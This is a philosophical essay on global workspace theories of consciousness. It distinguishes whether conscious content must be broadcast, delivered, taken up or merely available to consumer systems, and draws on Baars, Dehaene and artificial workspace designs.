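# Global broadcast and mere availability in workspace theories of consciousness

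## What workspace theories claim and where they are ambiguous

Workspace theories are scientific theories of consciousness that share the claim that a mental content (a name, a colour, a pain, a thought) is conscious when it is in the global workspace, a central exchange that serves many specialised systems at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the first such theory in 1988. In 1998 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues proposed the global neuronal workspace hypothesis, a version tied to particular networks in the brain. In the manuscript *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls workspace theory probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, though he doubts that anyone can show it holds for every possible mind.

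Workspace theories are ambiguous about what it takes for a content to "serve" speech, memory, planning and the other systems. These systems might have to actually use a content for it to count as conscious, or it might be enough that they could use it. Workspace theorists have written sentences that support either reading, sometimes within a few lines of each other. The choice affects which contents, and which machines, count as conscious.

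### From one system to many

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, gives an everyday example. In it, a student is trying to recall an ancient Chinese philosopher. Some process in her searches her memory and returns "Zhuangzi" without flooding her mind with German philosophers or dog breeds, and she has no idea how it works. Meanwhile, another system is turning the noise from the next room into words, and a third is ready to convert her intention to type into finger movements. Theorists often call such systems modules, usually in a loose sense that doesn't require them to be sealed off from one another. They run in parallel, and most of what each one computes stays inside it.

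Once the name has come to her, she can say it, type it, use it as a premise, picture the man, try to fix him in memory for an exam, or realise that the scrawl in her lecture notes must be his name. All of these jobs are done by systems that had no part in finding the name, so it has to get from one place to many. Workspace theorists propose that the systems pool what they have in a single shared space that each can draw on, rather than sending it along separate lines from each system to every other. A consumer is any specialised system that can receive content from this workspace. Consumers can also supply content. Memory, for example, supplies the name and a moment later may store the fact that she remembered it.

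Contents compete to enter the workspace, and attention strongly affects which ones succeed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *A Case for AI Consciousness* describes some of the laboratory effects that workspace theorists explain this way. In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, and the viewer sees the two pictures alternately but never together. In the attentional blink, two items appear in quick succession, and a viewer who attends to the first misses the second, while a viewer who wasn't attending to the first sees the second easily. The eyes and early visual system process the second item in both cases, so on the workspace account the viewer misses it because it doesn't enter the workspace. Similarly, a phone that rings just as the student is about to recall the name can keep the name from entering.

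Workspace theorists disagree about how sharp the workspace's boundary is. Dehaene holds that entry is all or nothing, so a content either falls short or goes out to every consumer that can receive it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred to speak of "fame in the brain", which comes in degrees, so a content might influence some systems but never reach others. Some visual illusions seem to fit Dennett's view. Schwitzgebel mentions cases in which people report that one object looks smaller than another, yet open their fingers to the same, correct width when they reach for the two objects. Defenders of the dominant, all-or-nothing version can treat these cases as exceptions or attribute them to communication between modules outside the workspace.

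### Access and experience

The word "conscious" has two meanings here, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise the distinction, a state is access conscious to the extent that it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. A state is phenomenally conscious if it has experiential properties, meaning that there is something it is like to be in it. The student's thought of Zhuangzi is plainly access conscious, since she can report it and reason from it. Whether it also feels like anything to have the name in mind is a further question, though most people would readily say it does.

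Workspace theories are well suited to explaining access consciousness, but whether they also explain experience is disputed. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) treats global workspace theory as an account of access consciousness, and adds that being in the workspace is necessary for a content to be conscious but perhaps not sufficient. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that if the theory covers only access, it leaves open why broadcast should come with any experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, interpret the theory as a claim about both access and phenomenal consciousness, on which being in the workspace is what makes information phenomenally conscious. They need this to hold only as a matter of natural law, so they can allow that a being with a workspace and no inner life is possible under different laws of nature.

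They also complain that the theory's proponents are not always clear about which kind of consciousness they mean, which seems fair. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020), a review that Dehaene co-wrote, defines both terms and states that it will use "consciousness" to mean conscious access. On the same page, it says that the original theory takes the wide accessibility of information to constitute "conscious experience". Dehaene and Changeux (2011) had already combined access and experience by defining conscious processing as "a reportable subjective experience".

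Dehaene probably doesn't believe that experience is something further to explain once global availability has been explained. In *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) repeats the claim he first published with Lionel Naccache in 2001 that the global availability of information is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state. He also acknowledges the dissent of Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who suspect that people may already experience a strong stimulus they aren't attending to, even though they can't report it.

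Introspection doesn't help much in deciding between them. Some people are sure they feel their feet in their shoes all day. If they do, it's hard to believe that the feeling is in the workspace all that time, since the workspace holds only a few things at once. But as Schwitzgebel notes, they may have the feeling only when they check for it, like someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it's on whenever they look. People who deny having the constant feeling may have it and forget it.

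Block's access consciousness is itself a matter of availability. If a workspace theory explains only access consciousness, then a content that many systems could use is conscious in that sense, more or less by definition, whether or not any of them uses it. Experience is not defined this way, so someone who holds that the workspace explains what it is like to have "Zhuangzi" in mind needs a reason to think either that availability is enough to produce the experience or that actual use is required.

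### Broadcast, or the chance of it

Authors seldom address this choice when they state the theory. Butlin and colleagues (2023) drew up an influential list of conditions for judging whether an AI system has a workspace, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reproduce. One condition is headed "global broadcast" but defined as "availability of information in the workspace to all modules". In ordinary English, these differ. A radio station that is broadcasting is sending something out, whereas a book on an open shelf is available even if nobody touches it. Under the heading, the student's workspace has to send the name to her speech and typing systems, while under the definition those systems only have to be able to get it.

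Schwitzgebel moves between broadcast and availability within a single paragraph. He writes that some information is widely shared, "influencing or available to influence" many other processes. The "or" leaves open whether the information must actually influence them. He then describes being in the workspace as being available to influence other processes, but a line later calls the conscious contents "widely broadcast", a phrase he takes from Mashour and colleagues. His example is also ambiguous. The thought of Zhuangzi "cascades downstream", which sounds like something that happens, but then the person *might* say the name or *might* type it. He is accurately summarising a literature that is itself ambiguous, and the ambiguity doesn't damage his own argument that the theory can't settle whether AI systems are conscious.

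A sensible way to reconcile the two words is to treat broadcast as the event and availability as its result. Mashour and colleagues say roughly this when they write that broadcasting "implies that the information in the workspace becomes available" to many local processors. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies the same order to a famous experiment in which people watching a basketball game fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. On its account, no broadcast took place, so the gorilla remained unavailable for report. This resolves the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't say whether content is conscious because it is broadcast or because it becomes available as a result. It also doesn't cover whether the content is then used, since a system may do nothing with content that becomes available to it.

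Other authors use stronger or weaker wording. Baars and Franklin (2003) describe the contents of the workspace as "widely distributed" to many unconscious networks, which suggests that the networks actually receive them. *AI Zombies*, an academic paper on workspace theory and machine consciousness, says in its abstract that a representation becomes conscious when it enters a workspace "from which it can be broadcast". Taken literally, this does not even require the broadcast to happen. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, start from the claim that information becomes conscious when it goes out to processes that "use" it, but by the end of their first paragraph the condition is that other processes "can access and use it".

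Some of this is surely just loose writing. People write "can be" in abstracts without meaning to take a stand on dispositions, so we can't infer a theorist's position from a single sentence. The looseness has probably also survived because the two conditions go together nearly all the time in a healthy human brain. Mashour and colleagues describe hub areas so densely connected that whatever reaches one of them quickly becomes available to the others. The everyday evidence for the theory doesn't separate the conditions either. Schwitzgebel rightly observes that we don't commonly feel a pain that we can't report or act on. But this is a fact about what people are *able* to do with their pains, and it would hold whether consciousness required the use or only the ability.

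### Where the choice matters

The availability and uptake readings give different answers if the story is changed. Suppose the name "Zhuangzi" enters the student's workspace, and a fraction of a second later a fire alarm drives it out. She hasn't said or typed it, and its presence changed nothing in her speech, memory or planning systems. She was conscious of the name on the availability reading, because all those systems could have used it, but not on the uptake reading, which requires a content to make a difference inside many consumers before it is conscious. On an intermediate reading, the name must reach the consumers but need not change anything in them. Asking her afterwards won't settle the question, because to answer she would have to remember the name, and then memory would have taken it up.

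On the uptake reading, a silent change in memory or planning counts as uptake, so she doesn't have to speak or move. Mashour and colleagues stress that conscious access can occur without any overt report. On the availability reading, "available" must mean that the content is already in the workspace, where a consumer system can read it with no further competition. This reading therefore doesn't make her conscious of everything she could bring to mind. The name had been available to her in a loose sense for years, but it was in long-term memory and had to compete successfully for entry to the workspace before her other systems could use it.

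Schwitzgebel suggests that racist assumptions might affect someone's mood, facial expression and choice of words without that person ever being aware of them. If uptake, or influence on many systems, were sufficient for consciousness, those assumptions would be conscious. A workspace theorist can answer that the assumptions influence each system locally, without passing through the workspace. That may well be right, but it means that a content has to be taken up *from the workspace* to be conscious, so uptake alone is not sufficient.

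The difference between broadcast and availability arises even in ordinary computers. A computer may hold a number in memory that dozens of programs have permission to read but none does. The number qualifies as workspace content if it only has to be available to many systems, but not if those systems have to take it up. A defender of the availability reading will probably reply that the memory isn't a workspace, because the number never competed for its place there. That reply is reasonable, but it makes what is conscious depend mostly on how contents enter the workspace.

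An example in Dehaene's lecture shows how easy the issue is to miss. A driver notices that the low-fuel light is on, and Dehaene asks why she is aware of it when her car, which has sophisticated electronics, is not. His answer is that current machines consist of special-purpose programs, so one program may "know" a piece of information while the others ignore it, which in the human brain is the mark of unconscious processing. He proposes a shared workspace or "blackboard" that makes the information available to the whole system. But a navigation program might ignore the fuel level because it has no way of reading it, or because it can read it but never does. A blackboard fixes only the first problem, and the availability and uptake readings disagree about whether the second matters.

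## Available, delivered, taken up and used

To state the readings precisely, let p be a content in the workspace, such as the name "Zhuangzi", and let c be a single consumer, such as the student's speech system. Four relations can hold between them:

- Availability: c would get p if it read the workspace, without p having to win any further competition.
- Delivery: p reaches c's input.
- Uptake: c's internal state would have been different if the workspace had held something else.
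- Use: c combines p with information of its own, or acts on it.

The availability reading requires that p be available to many consumers at once, the delivery reading that it be delivered to many at once, and the uptake reading that many take it up at once. A stricter version of the uptake reading would require that many consumers use p.

### How each relation can hold without the next

A design for an artificial workspace shows how content can be available to a module without being delivered to it. VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, propose connecting separately trained neural networks through a shared space. For each module, this space contains an "internal copy", which holds content in that module's own code. When the vision module recognises a tiger, the workspace translates this content into all the other codes at once, so the word "tiger"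 appears in the language module's copy and a plan to flee appears in the motor module's. But the motor module receives nothing, and so cannot carry out the plan, until the system connects it to its copy.

The plan meets the definition of being available to the motor module even though attention decides which modules get connected, because the content has already been selected and attention only has to select the reader. Someone who objects that this isn't really availability can adopt a stricter definition, under which p is available only to modules that are already connected. In this particular design, anything available in that sense is also delivered.

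Delivery without uptake is easy to arrange in a neural network, because each unit multiplies its incoming signals by learned weights. If the weights on the workspace signal are all zero, p arrives and changes nothing. He and Wu found something close to this in a network they had trained. When they replaced the message in its workspace with one from another input, the network usually still gave its original answer. This shows only that the message's content made little difference to the output. The message may still have changed something inside the receiving module without affecting the answer.

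A memory system could take up content without using it. Suppose it has a small buffer that copies whatever arrives and overwrites it a moment later. While the buffer holds "Zhuangzi", the state of the memory system depends on the workspace content. But if nothing reads the buffer before the next item replaces the name, the system has not combined the name with anything or acted on it.

Use is harder to define. In an example from He and Wu, a network has one module that stores who is holding each object and another that stores where each person is. The network has to output the location of the football. In one version, which they call recombination, the first module sends the name of the person with the ball, and the second looks up that person's location in its own memory. In the other, which they call relay, the message already contains the location, and the second module just passes it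 on. They count only recombination as the kind of use that workspace theory describes.

That seems too narrow as a general definition. A speech system that pronounces the name it receives is acting on it, even if it adds no information, and excluding this would be odd for a theory that relies so heavily on what people can report. So relay counts as use under the definition above. He and Wu's distinction still matters for anyone who thinks a workspace exists to let specialists pool their information, because relay involves no pooling.

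### What the test for uptake can miss

The definition of uptake compares what happened with what would have happened if the workspace had held something else, not if it had been empty. An alerting system, for example, might become more active whenever anything new arrives. Emptying the workspace would change the system's state, but replacing "Zhuangzi" with "Kant" wouldn't, so the system responds to the arrival without taking up the name. Uptake can also be partial. If a system registers only that the content is a person's name, its state would change if "refrigerator" replaced "Zhuangzi", but not if "Kant" did.

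The comparison can mislead when the same content reaches a consumer by a second route. Suppose the process that searches the student's memory sends the name both to the workspace and directly to her speech system. If an experimenter replaces the name in the workspace with another one, the speech system may still receive "Zhuangzi" directly and end up in the same state as before. The test would then show no uptake. That could be wrong, because in the original case the workspace signal may have arrived first and produced that state without any contribution from the direct signal. Philosophers of causation call this problem preemption.

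The second route can also produce the opposite error. If the experimenter changes what the memory search finds, the new name travels along both routes, and the speech system changes even if it has never responded to the workspace. The experimenter can avoid this error by changing the workspace content while keeping the direct line unchanged.

Preemption is harder to deal with, though it helps to insert conflicting content rather than just switch the workspace off. He and Wu report a two-route network in which switching off the workspace did little harm, even though swapping its message showed that the network was using its content. But conflicting content may not reveal anything if the consumer always follows the direct route when the two disagree. A positive result, with the other route held fixed, is therefore better evidence of uptake than a negative result is of its absence.

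### Inside the workspace, or merely able to get in

A content outside the workspace is available only in a loose sense, as the name was while still in the student's long-term memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe experiments, also discussed by Baars, in which people attend to one of two streams of speech or text. Something in the other stream can still become conscious if it is important or emotional enough.

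*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) gives the example of a language model that tracks how many characters it has written in a line, which helps it predict where the line will end. The count normally stays outside the set of internal representations that Dehaene and Naccache compare to a workspace, but it enters that set when a task requires the model to work with the number explicitly. Dehaene uses the word "preconscious" for the corresponding contents in people, which are strong enough to enter the workspace but currently lack attention.

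A practical test for telling the two properties apart is whether a consumer could get the content without any change to the workspace's contents. If it could, the content is available in the sense that the availability reading requires. If the content would first have to enter the workspace, and perhaps displace something else, it is not available in that sense.

A content may also have effects while it is still outside the workspace. In the two-stream experiments, words in the unattended stream can influence how people interpret an ambiguous word, such as "bank", in the stream they are following.

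### How many consumers, and how soon

Each of the four relations holds between a content and one consumer, so a theory must also specify how many consumers are enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that published conditions range from some modules to every module, and their own condition requires "sufficiently many".

How demanding "all" is depends on which relation it applies to. It's fairly easy to satisfy for availability, because everyone can read a board in plain view without anything further happening, but very hard to satisfy for uptake. If every consumer had to change, the student could fail to be conscious of "Zhuangzi" merely because the system that controls her balance didn't change in response. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject "all" even for broadcast, because they think adding a module that can only send information shouldn't extinguish a system's consciousness.

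"Sufficiently many" avoids these results, but it leaves open how many consumers are needed and which ones matter. Speech, memory and planning might together be enough, while five systems that each adjust a different eye muscle might not. VanRullen and Kanai list the minimum number of modules among their unanswered questions, and ask at what point a connection between two or three senses becomes a global workspace. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) estimate how strongly the evidence supports consciousness in various systems. They describe workspace theory only by its general features, and say it is unclear how strictly to apply requirements that scientists developed for humans. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means their model can't be used to find the threshold.

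There is a further point about what the many consumers must have in common. "There is one content that many consumers receive" is a stronger claim than "many consumers each receive some content". In symbols, with R for any of the four relations, the workspace condition has the form

∃p such that R(p, c) for many c,

and not the form

for many c, ∃p such that R(p, c).

Broadcast requires the same content to go to many recipients. A post office that delivers a different letter to every house therefore satisfies only the weaker claim.

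Each condition also depends on time. He and Wu's main network computes each word of its answer in four rounds, and in each round its modules read what they wrote in the previous one. The network resets after the fourth round, so no module can read what was written in that round. A module would have received it in a fifth round, but if that were enough to make a message available, a message that no module could ever read would count. Availability therefore has to mean that the consumer has an opportunity to read the message within some period.

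The choice of period has odder consequences on the uptake reading. When the name enters the student's workspace, her memory and speech systems haven't had time to react. If uptake within half a second is enough, then either her experience starts only when enough systems have changed, or it starts at entry and depends on what those systems do afterwards. The first option is easier to accept because it implies only a delay. A very long period is a problem for any version. If a system reads the content an hour later, it would be strange to conclude that the person was conscious of it throughout the hour.

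### Hubs, direct lines and what they carry

A large system needs far fewer connections with a workspace than with what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a "pairwise" architecture, in which modules communicate directly. Connecting each of n modules directly to every other module takes n(n − 1) one-way links, while connecting each module to and from a central hub takes 2n.

With three modules, full pairwise wiring and a hub both need six links. With 10 modules, pairwise wiring needs 90 links and a hub needs 20. With 100 modules, the numbers are 9,900 and 200. This difference is a good reason for a large system to have a hub, but we can't infer from it what the hub does with a message.

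An ordinary call through a telephone exchange passes through a central hub but goes to one chosen recipient, so access is point-to-point. In a network of 10 modules where every pair is linked, a module can transmit one-to-many without a central exchange by sending the same content down all nine of its outgoing links. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) raises a related possibility, that a high-capacity AI system could make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without needing a special workspace.

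He and Wu's network combines a hub with one-to-many transmission in a way that is simple enough to write down. In each round r, every module e writes a packet p_e, and the network forms the next broadcast b as a weighted sum:

b^(r+1) = Σ_e π_e^r p_e^r.

The weights π come from a learned competition between the four modules and an empty option. Every module then gets the same b as an input to its next round of processing. The equation therefore guarantees delivery to all four modules but not that any of them responds, so He and Wu have to test for a response separately. They also built a version with point-to-point communication, and their evidence of recombination carried over to it, so consumers can evidently make good use of a message that isn't broadcast.

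A wiring diagram can show that a hub is able to supply many consumers with the same content, but whether a particular content was delivered or taken up depends on what happened on that occasion.

### Five consumers and four situations

Suppose the student has five consumers (speech, memory, planning, movement and visual imagery) and "many" means at least three. The content is again "Zhuangzi", and only responses within the chosen period count.

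| Situation | Available to | Delivered to | Taken up by | Availability reading | Delivery reading | Uptake reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| The name is in the workspace, but no consumer reads it | 5 | 0 | 0 | Conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| The workspace sends the name to all five, but only memory changes | 5 | 5 | 1 | Conscious | Conscious | Not conscious |
| The workspace sends the name to all five, and all except movement change | 5 | 5 | 4 | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
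| The hub passes the name to speech alone, and no other consumer can read it | 1 | 1 | 1 | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

The verdicts would be the same if "many" meant two or four. If it meant all five, the uptake reading would no longer count the name as conscious when movement fails to respond. If one consumer were enough, the private message to speech would make the name conscious on all three readings, so the condition would no longer require content to be shared widely.

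A longer period can change the verdict too. If no consumer reads the name at first, but four read it and respond a second later, a two-second period moves the case from the top row to the third. Requiring use could change the verdict again. Suppose every consumer except movement responds, but only speech and planning use the name, while memory and imagery briefly register it. Then four consumers take it up but only two use it, which is not enough for someone who requires three users.

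The private message is a problem for all three readings. The student might say "Zhuangzi" aloud, and most experimenters would take this as a sign that she was conscious of the name, but under all three readings she wasn't. A workspace theorist can reply that this doesn't happen in a healthy human brain, where a content that reaches speech through the workspace is also accessible to memory and planning. That is plausible, but it depends on how human brains are organised, so it may not hold for a machine built differently.

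### Sorting the published conditions

Butlin and colleagues define global broadcast as availability to all modules, which is the strictest version of the availability reading. But in their explanation, they add that information must flow back to the modules that process the system's inputs and influence what those modules do, which is at least delivery and probably uptake. They also divide broadcast into selection for the workspace and uptake by consumers, and leave open which of the two makes a state conscious.

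*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems might matter morally, repeats the list of conditions but omits the word "availability", requiring "global broadcast of information in the workspace to all modules". The omission is probably just an abbreviation, but taken literally it replaces an availability condition with a delivery condition. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* stays closer to the availability reading and describes the workspace as making information accessible to modules.

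VanRullen and Kanai's condition belongs with the availability reading, although its wording suggests delivery to every module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, following VanRullen and Kanai's own phrasing, summarise it as requiring that a content, once copied into the workspace, be "immediately broadcast into the latent space of all other modules", where a latent space is the internal code in which a module represents things. But VanRullen and Kanai explain that the translated content may go no further than the internal copies, and that it is then "available" to the modules but not necessarily used.

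Their design also complicates the idea that everything in the workspace is conscious. When the system sees the tiger, the plan to flee is in the workspace, translated and ready. VanRullen and Kanai nevertheless suggest that such translations aren't consciously perceived while their own modules remain disconnected. Presence in the workspace therefore doesn't seem to be enough for conscious perception. The tiger, which is consciously perceived, is in the workspace too, but it also comes from a module that the system has connected.

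Other descriptions of artificial workspaces more clearly describe delivery. In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023), from the same line of research, the workspace representation goes automatically to all modules. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) contrasts passive shared memory with a broadcast that reaches every processor at once. Each processor then evaluates the content according to its speciality, so it could still ignore what it receives. *From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests a stronger condition when it describes contents as being sent out widely and "used by" the specialised modules, but its list of what an AI system would need mentions only a competitive hub that broadcasts information.

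Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, also describe delivery, but to fewer recipients. They argue that an existing neural network design, the Perceiver, works as a workspace, and they have it broadcast to a set of *relevant* modules that can change from moment to moment, a compromise between sending a content to every module and sending it to one. But their experiments scored the network on its answers to tasks with digits, and those answers came from a single motor module. Good scores therefore show that this module can use what the workspace holds, not that many modules do.

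Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require the workspace to broadcast its representations back to "sufficiently many" modules. They define broadcast as sending information to a wide range of modules "for use in further parallel processing". The phrase gives the purpose of sending it, and a message can fail to serve its purpose, so this is a delivery condition with a flexible quantifier. (They also use the word "uptake", but for the entry of content into the workspace.)

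But this is their condition for a *system* to be conscious. They say in a footnote that a particular representation is conscious just in case the workspace of a conscious system is manipulating it. This doesn't require the representation itself to have been broadcast. If the student's workspace normally broadcasts what it holds, but a fire alarm displaces "Zhuangzi" while the workspace is still manipulating the name and hasn't yet broadcast it, then on their view she was conscious of it. Anyone who applies the delivery reading to individual contents has to deny this.

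## Baars: broadcast that depends on a response from its receivers

The original version of the theory depends on a reply from the consumers, which none of these conditions includes. Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, compares the mind to an auditorium full of experts who face a problem that none of them can solve alone. Each expert speaks a jargon that the others only partly follow, so they communicate by writing on a blackboard, an arrangement he took from AI programs of the 1970s. Messages on the blackboard correspond to conscious contents, and the experts to unconscious "processors", his word for the specialised systems that supply and consume workspace content.

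### How a message gets in and stays in

Processors first compete and cooperate to place a message. Baars illustrates this with the rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". The listener has to hear the same sounds as "I scream" at the start and "ice cream" at the end. One processor proposes words that fit the sounds, another predicts whether a verb or a noun comes next, and a third checks whether the result makes sense. Each can raise or lower a proposed reading's activation, a number representing how likely the reading is to become conscious. If its activation falls too low, a reading with higher activation replaces it.

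The winning message then goes to the whole system, and each processor responds only if it can use the message. Baars compares this to the search for a child lost in a large city. If the child isn't near home or school, it makes sense to broadcast an appeal to every inhabitant, although only a few will recognise it as relevant. The searchers can't send the appeal to those few alone, because nobody knows in advance who they are.

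In this model, therefore, a message reaches everyone, but not everyone has to respond. The model doesn't clearly distinguish delivering a message from making it available, though. Baars writes that a message must be "potentially available to anyone in the audience", which fits a blackboard that experts may or may not read. He also says the experts could do without the blackboard if each had a megaphone, wired so that switching one on switched off the rest. He calls the two arrangements functionally equivalent, even though a megaphone delivers a message and a blackboard only makes it available.

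In the last step, processors that can still gain from a message send back feedback that strengthens it, and the message stays in the workspace as long as it has enough of this support. Baars calls this the "Nielsen ratings of the mind", after the American survey that measures how many people watch each television programme. As processors finish with the message, their support falls away and another message can take its place. He suggests that this feedback may depend on the nerve fibres that run from the cortex back to the thalamus, a deep brain structure that he thinks helps to broadcast content.

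Baars later made a theatre his main image for the workspace, with conscious contents in a bright spot on the stage and the processors as an audience in the dark. A commentary in The Integrity Papers stresses that no homunculus, or little person in the head, watches the performance, since the audience is just the other modules. In the 1988 model, the processors' responses help to determine how long contents stay in the workspace, although the theatre image can make the processors seem passive.

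### When a message stops being news

Baars holds that a conscious message must be informative, meaning that it reduces uncertainty in the processors that receive it. He borrows this idea from the mathematical theory of information. In the simplest case, where a receiver treats n possibilities as equally likely, a message that picks out one of them carries

log₂ n

bits of information. If the student's memory system had narrowed the philosopher down to eight names, "Zhuangzi" would carry three bits. Once only one possibility remains, n is 1 and repeating the name carries no information at all. The message is then redundant, and its receivers stop supporting it. Because the amount depends on the receiver's alternatives as well as on the message, the same message can become informative again if the receiver starts to consider new possibilities.

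This condition is stricter than the uptake reading because it requires many consumers to be *still adjusting* to a content, not just to have states that depend on it. Suppose the student's memory system has fully adjusted to "Zhuangzi" while the name is still in her workspace. The system is still taking up the name, because its state would be different if the workspace held "Kant" instead. But it has nothing left to learn, so on Baars's account it withdraws its support.

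His main evidence is a large set of "redundancy effects", in which people lose consciousness of something that repeats or stays the same. Smells fade for people who live with them, and most people soon stop feeling their clothes. Vision doesn't normally fade this way because the eyes constantly make tiny movements that change their input. In a 1960 experiment that Baars describes, Pritchard, Heron and Hebb cancelled out these movements by mounting a miniature projector on a contact lens, so that the picture moved with the eye, and the picture faded within a few seconds. Meanings seem to fade as well, since a word begins to sound empty when someone says it over and over. Baars concedes that this effect is hard to test cleanly, because repeating a word repeats its sound along with its meaning. He suggests using many paraphrases of one sentence instead.

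Baars argues that tired sense organs don't explain all this, because the nervous system goes on processing a stimulus after it has faded and responds again when the stimulus changes. He cites a finding that a nerve cell which had stopped responding to 300 electrical pulses per second still responded to rates below 280 or above 320, which an exhausted cell wouldn't do.

The experiment closest to Baars's claim about broadcasting comes from the neuroscientist E. R. John, who implanted electrodes throughout the brains of awake cats and showed them repeated flashes of light. At first, the flashes produced electrical activity everywhere in the brain. With repetition, the activity shrank to the visual pathways. Baars interprets the change as the global broadcast of a conscious message followed by the local processing of an unconscious one.

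John's recordings show that a stimulus can have widespread effects that contract as it becomes familiar. But Baars assumes that the cats were conscious of the first flashes because those flashes were new, so the experiment can't independently support a link between novelty and consciousness. It also doesn't show whether other regions first stopped supporting the message, as he proposes, or the visual system first stopped sending it, leaving them nothing to support. Similarly, in the contact-lens experiment, adaptation early in the visual system could have kept the picture out of the workspace altogether. Redundancy effects are good evidence that unchanging contents tend to leave consciousness, but much weaker evidence that they leave because their receivers stop responding.

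### Part of consciousness, or a cause of its lasting

The receivers' response might be part of what it is for a content to be conscious, or it might only keep the content in the workspace, where being broadcast makes it conscious. Suppose a device holds "Zhuangzi" in the student's workspace and keeps broadcasting it after every consumer has finished adjusting to it. If the response only serves to keep the name in the workspace, she remains conscious of it, because the device now keeps it there. If the response is part of consciousness, she stops being conscious of the name although the broadcast continues.

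Several of Baars's statements suggest that she would stop. He argues that informativeness is a necessary condition for conscious experience and puts it "on a par with" global broadcasting. He also writes that all conscious contents must trigger widespread adaptive processes, and that consciousness occurs while there is still uncertainty to reduce. In a preface added in 2011, he complained that many discussions of the theory deal with only one of its five proposed necessary conditions.

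But something can be necessary for consciousness without being part of it. People soon lose consciousness if their hearts stop, but a heartbeat isn't part of what consciousness is. In Baars's mechanism, the receivers' response has a causal role of this kind, as his treatment of what he calls the Threshold Paradox shows. The paradox is that a message needs supporters to get into the workspace, but it can't recruit them until the workspace has broadcast it. In one of his two solutions, a message gathers support as it moves through a series of increasingly global workspaces, like waiting rooms. In the other, every candidate message gets a moment of global access, too short for anyone to report. Messages that attract support get more time, and the extra time lets a person perceive and report them.

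The causal interpretation fits this mechanism better, but it makes the claim that a response is necessary look too strong, because anything else that held the message in place would work as well. Baars may not have intended to settle the matter. In the 2011 preface, he says that we can't know what consciousness "really is" until we have enough evidence and a mature theory. His book commits him to the view that many consumers respond to every conscious content in a human brain, but not that consciousness consists in their response.

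### From response to access, and partly back

In 2002 Baars restated the core of his theory as the "conscious access hypothesis", the idea that consciousness facilitates widespread access between otherwise independent brain functions. He drew seven predictions from it, none of which requires feedback from receivers or the fading of redundant messages. This looks like a move towards the availability reading.

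Here, however, "access" mostly means the conscious event's access to memory, learning and voluntary control, whereas on the availability reading those systems have access to the content. *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*, which summarises the hypothesis, describes consciousness as a gateway to many of the brain's capacities and says that conscious perception "enables access to widespread brain sources". If gaining access to memory means getting it to store or retrieve something, then memory has to respond, though "enables" suggests that it needn't do so every time.

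Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) again give the receivers' response a prominent role in their account of the brain, *Global workspace dynamics*. They compare a broadcast to a fire alarm, which has to reach many people because nobody can know beforehand exactly who will need to act. Receiving networks interpret the signal using their local knowledge, use it to update their own processes, and send signals back that refresh its source. That source can be anywhere in the cortex and thalamus, so on this account the workspace is not a single place in the brain.

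Even so, Baars and colleagues write that a broadcast "should evoke widespread adaptation", which describes an effect they expect it to have. A broadcast that evoked no adaptation would still have occurred. They list informativeness among the "proposed properties" of conscious events but don't repeat the argument that it is necessary. The shift since 1988 is probably one of emphasis, since Baars already wrote about availability in the original book and was still defending all five conditions in 2011.

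### Steady pains and very brief messages

Baars accepts that a single genuine counterexample would refute the claim that consciousness requires informativeness. One candidate is a steady hum that someone goes on hearing, but Baars offers several replies. The hum may vary slightly, or the listener's attention may wander and return, so that the hum is repeatedly new to the listener. It may also matter to the listener's goals. He gives the example of a sonar operator on a wartime submarine, whose survival depends on vigilance and who can to some extent keep a constant sound from fading as it usually would. The operator learns from each further second of unchanged sound that no enemy has appeared yet, so the sound is still informative even if it is monotonous.

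Other repeated stimuli change instead of disappearing for good. With the projector on the contact lens, the word "BEER" may fade and come back as "PEER" or "PEEP", and people who listen to a recording of "break" repeated for about a minute begin to hear "rake" or "wake". Baars suggests that the brain is now interpreting the signal in a different context, so the same signal carries new information.

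Chronic pain is harder to explain. Baars admits that it never fades permanently, but he doesn't return to it when he works through his explanations. The natural extension of his view is that pain remains significant, however familiar, because it bears on the goal of avoiding harm. But pain can be significant without providing new information. Someone who has had the same backache for ten years has no doubt that her back hurts or that she wants it to stop. Baars could reply that the pain disrupts each new thing she tries to do and so keeps causing her new problems. This is plausible while she is trying to work, but less so when she is lying still with nothing to do.

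These replies also risk explaining too much. If some unnoticed variation or change of context can make any persistent experience informative, no experience could count against the theory. To avoid this, Baars would need to measure how informative an experience is without relying on whether it stays conscious. He proposes experiments using stimuli with known information content, though these concern learning rather than pain.

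A better reply might be to separate feedback from informativeness. The systems that respond to bodily damage might keep supporting a pain after it stops giving them new information, perhaps because an injured animal does better if it can't forget its injury. The pain would stay conscious because its receivers keep supporting it, as Baars's mechanism requires. But Baars would then have to give up informativeness as a necessary condition for consciousness and treat redundancy effects as a fact about how most receivers behave.

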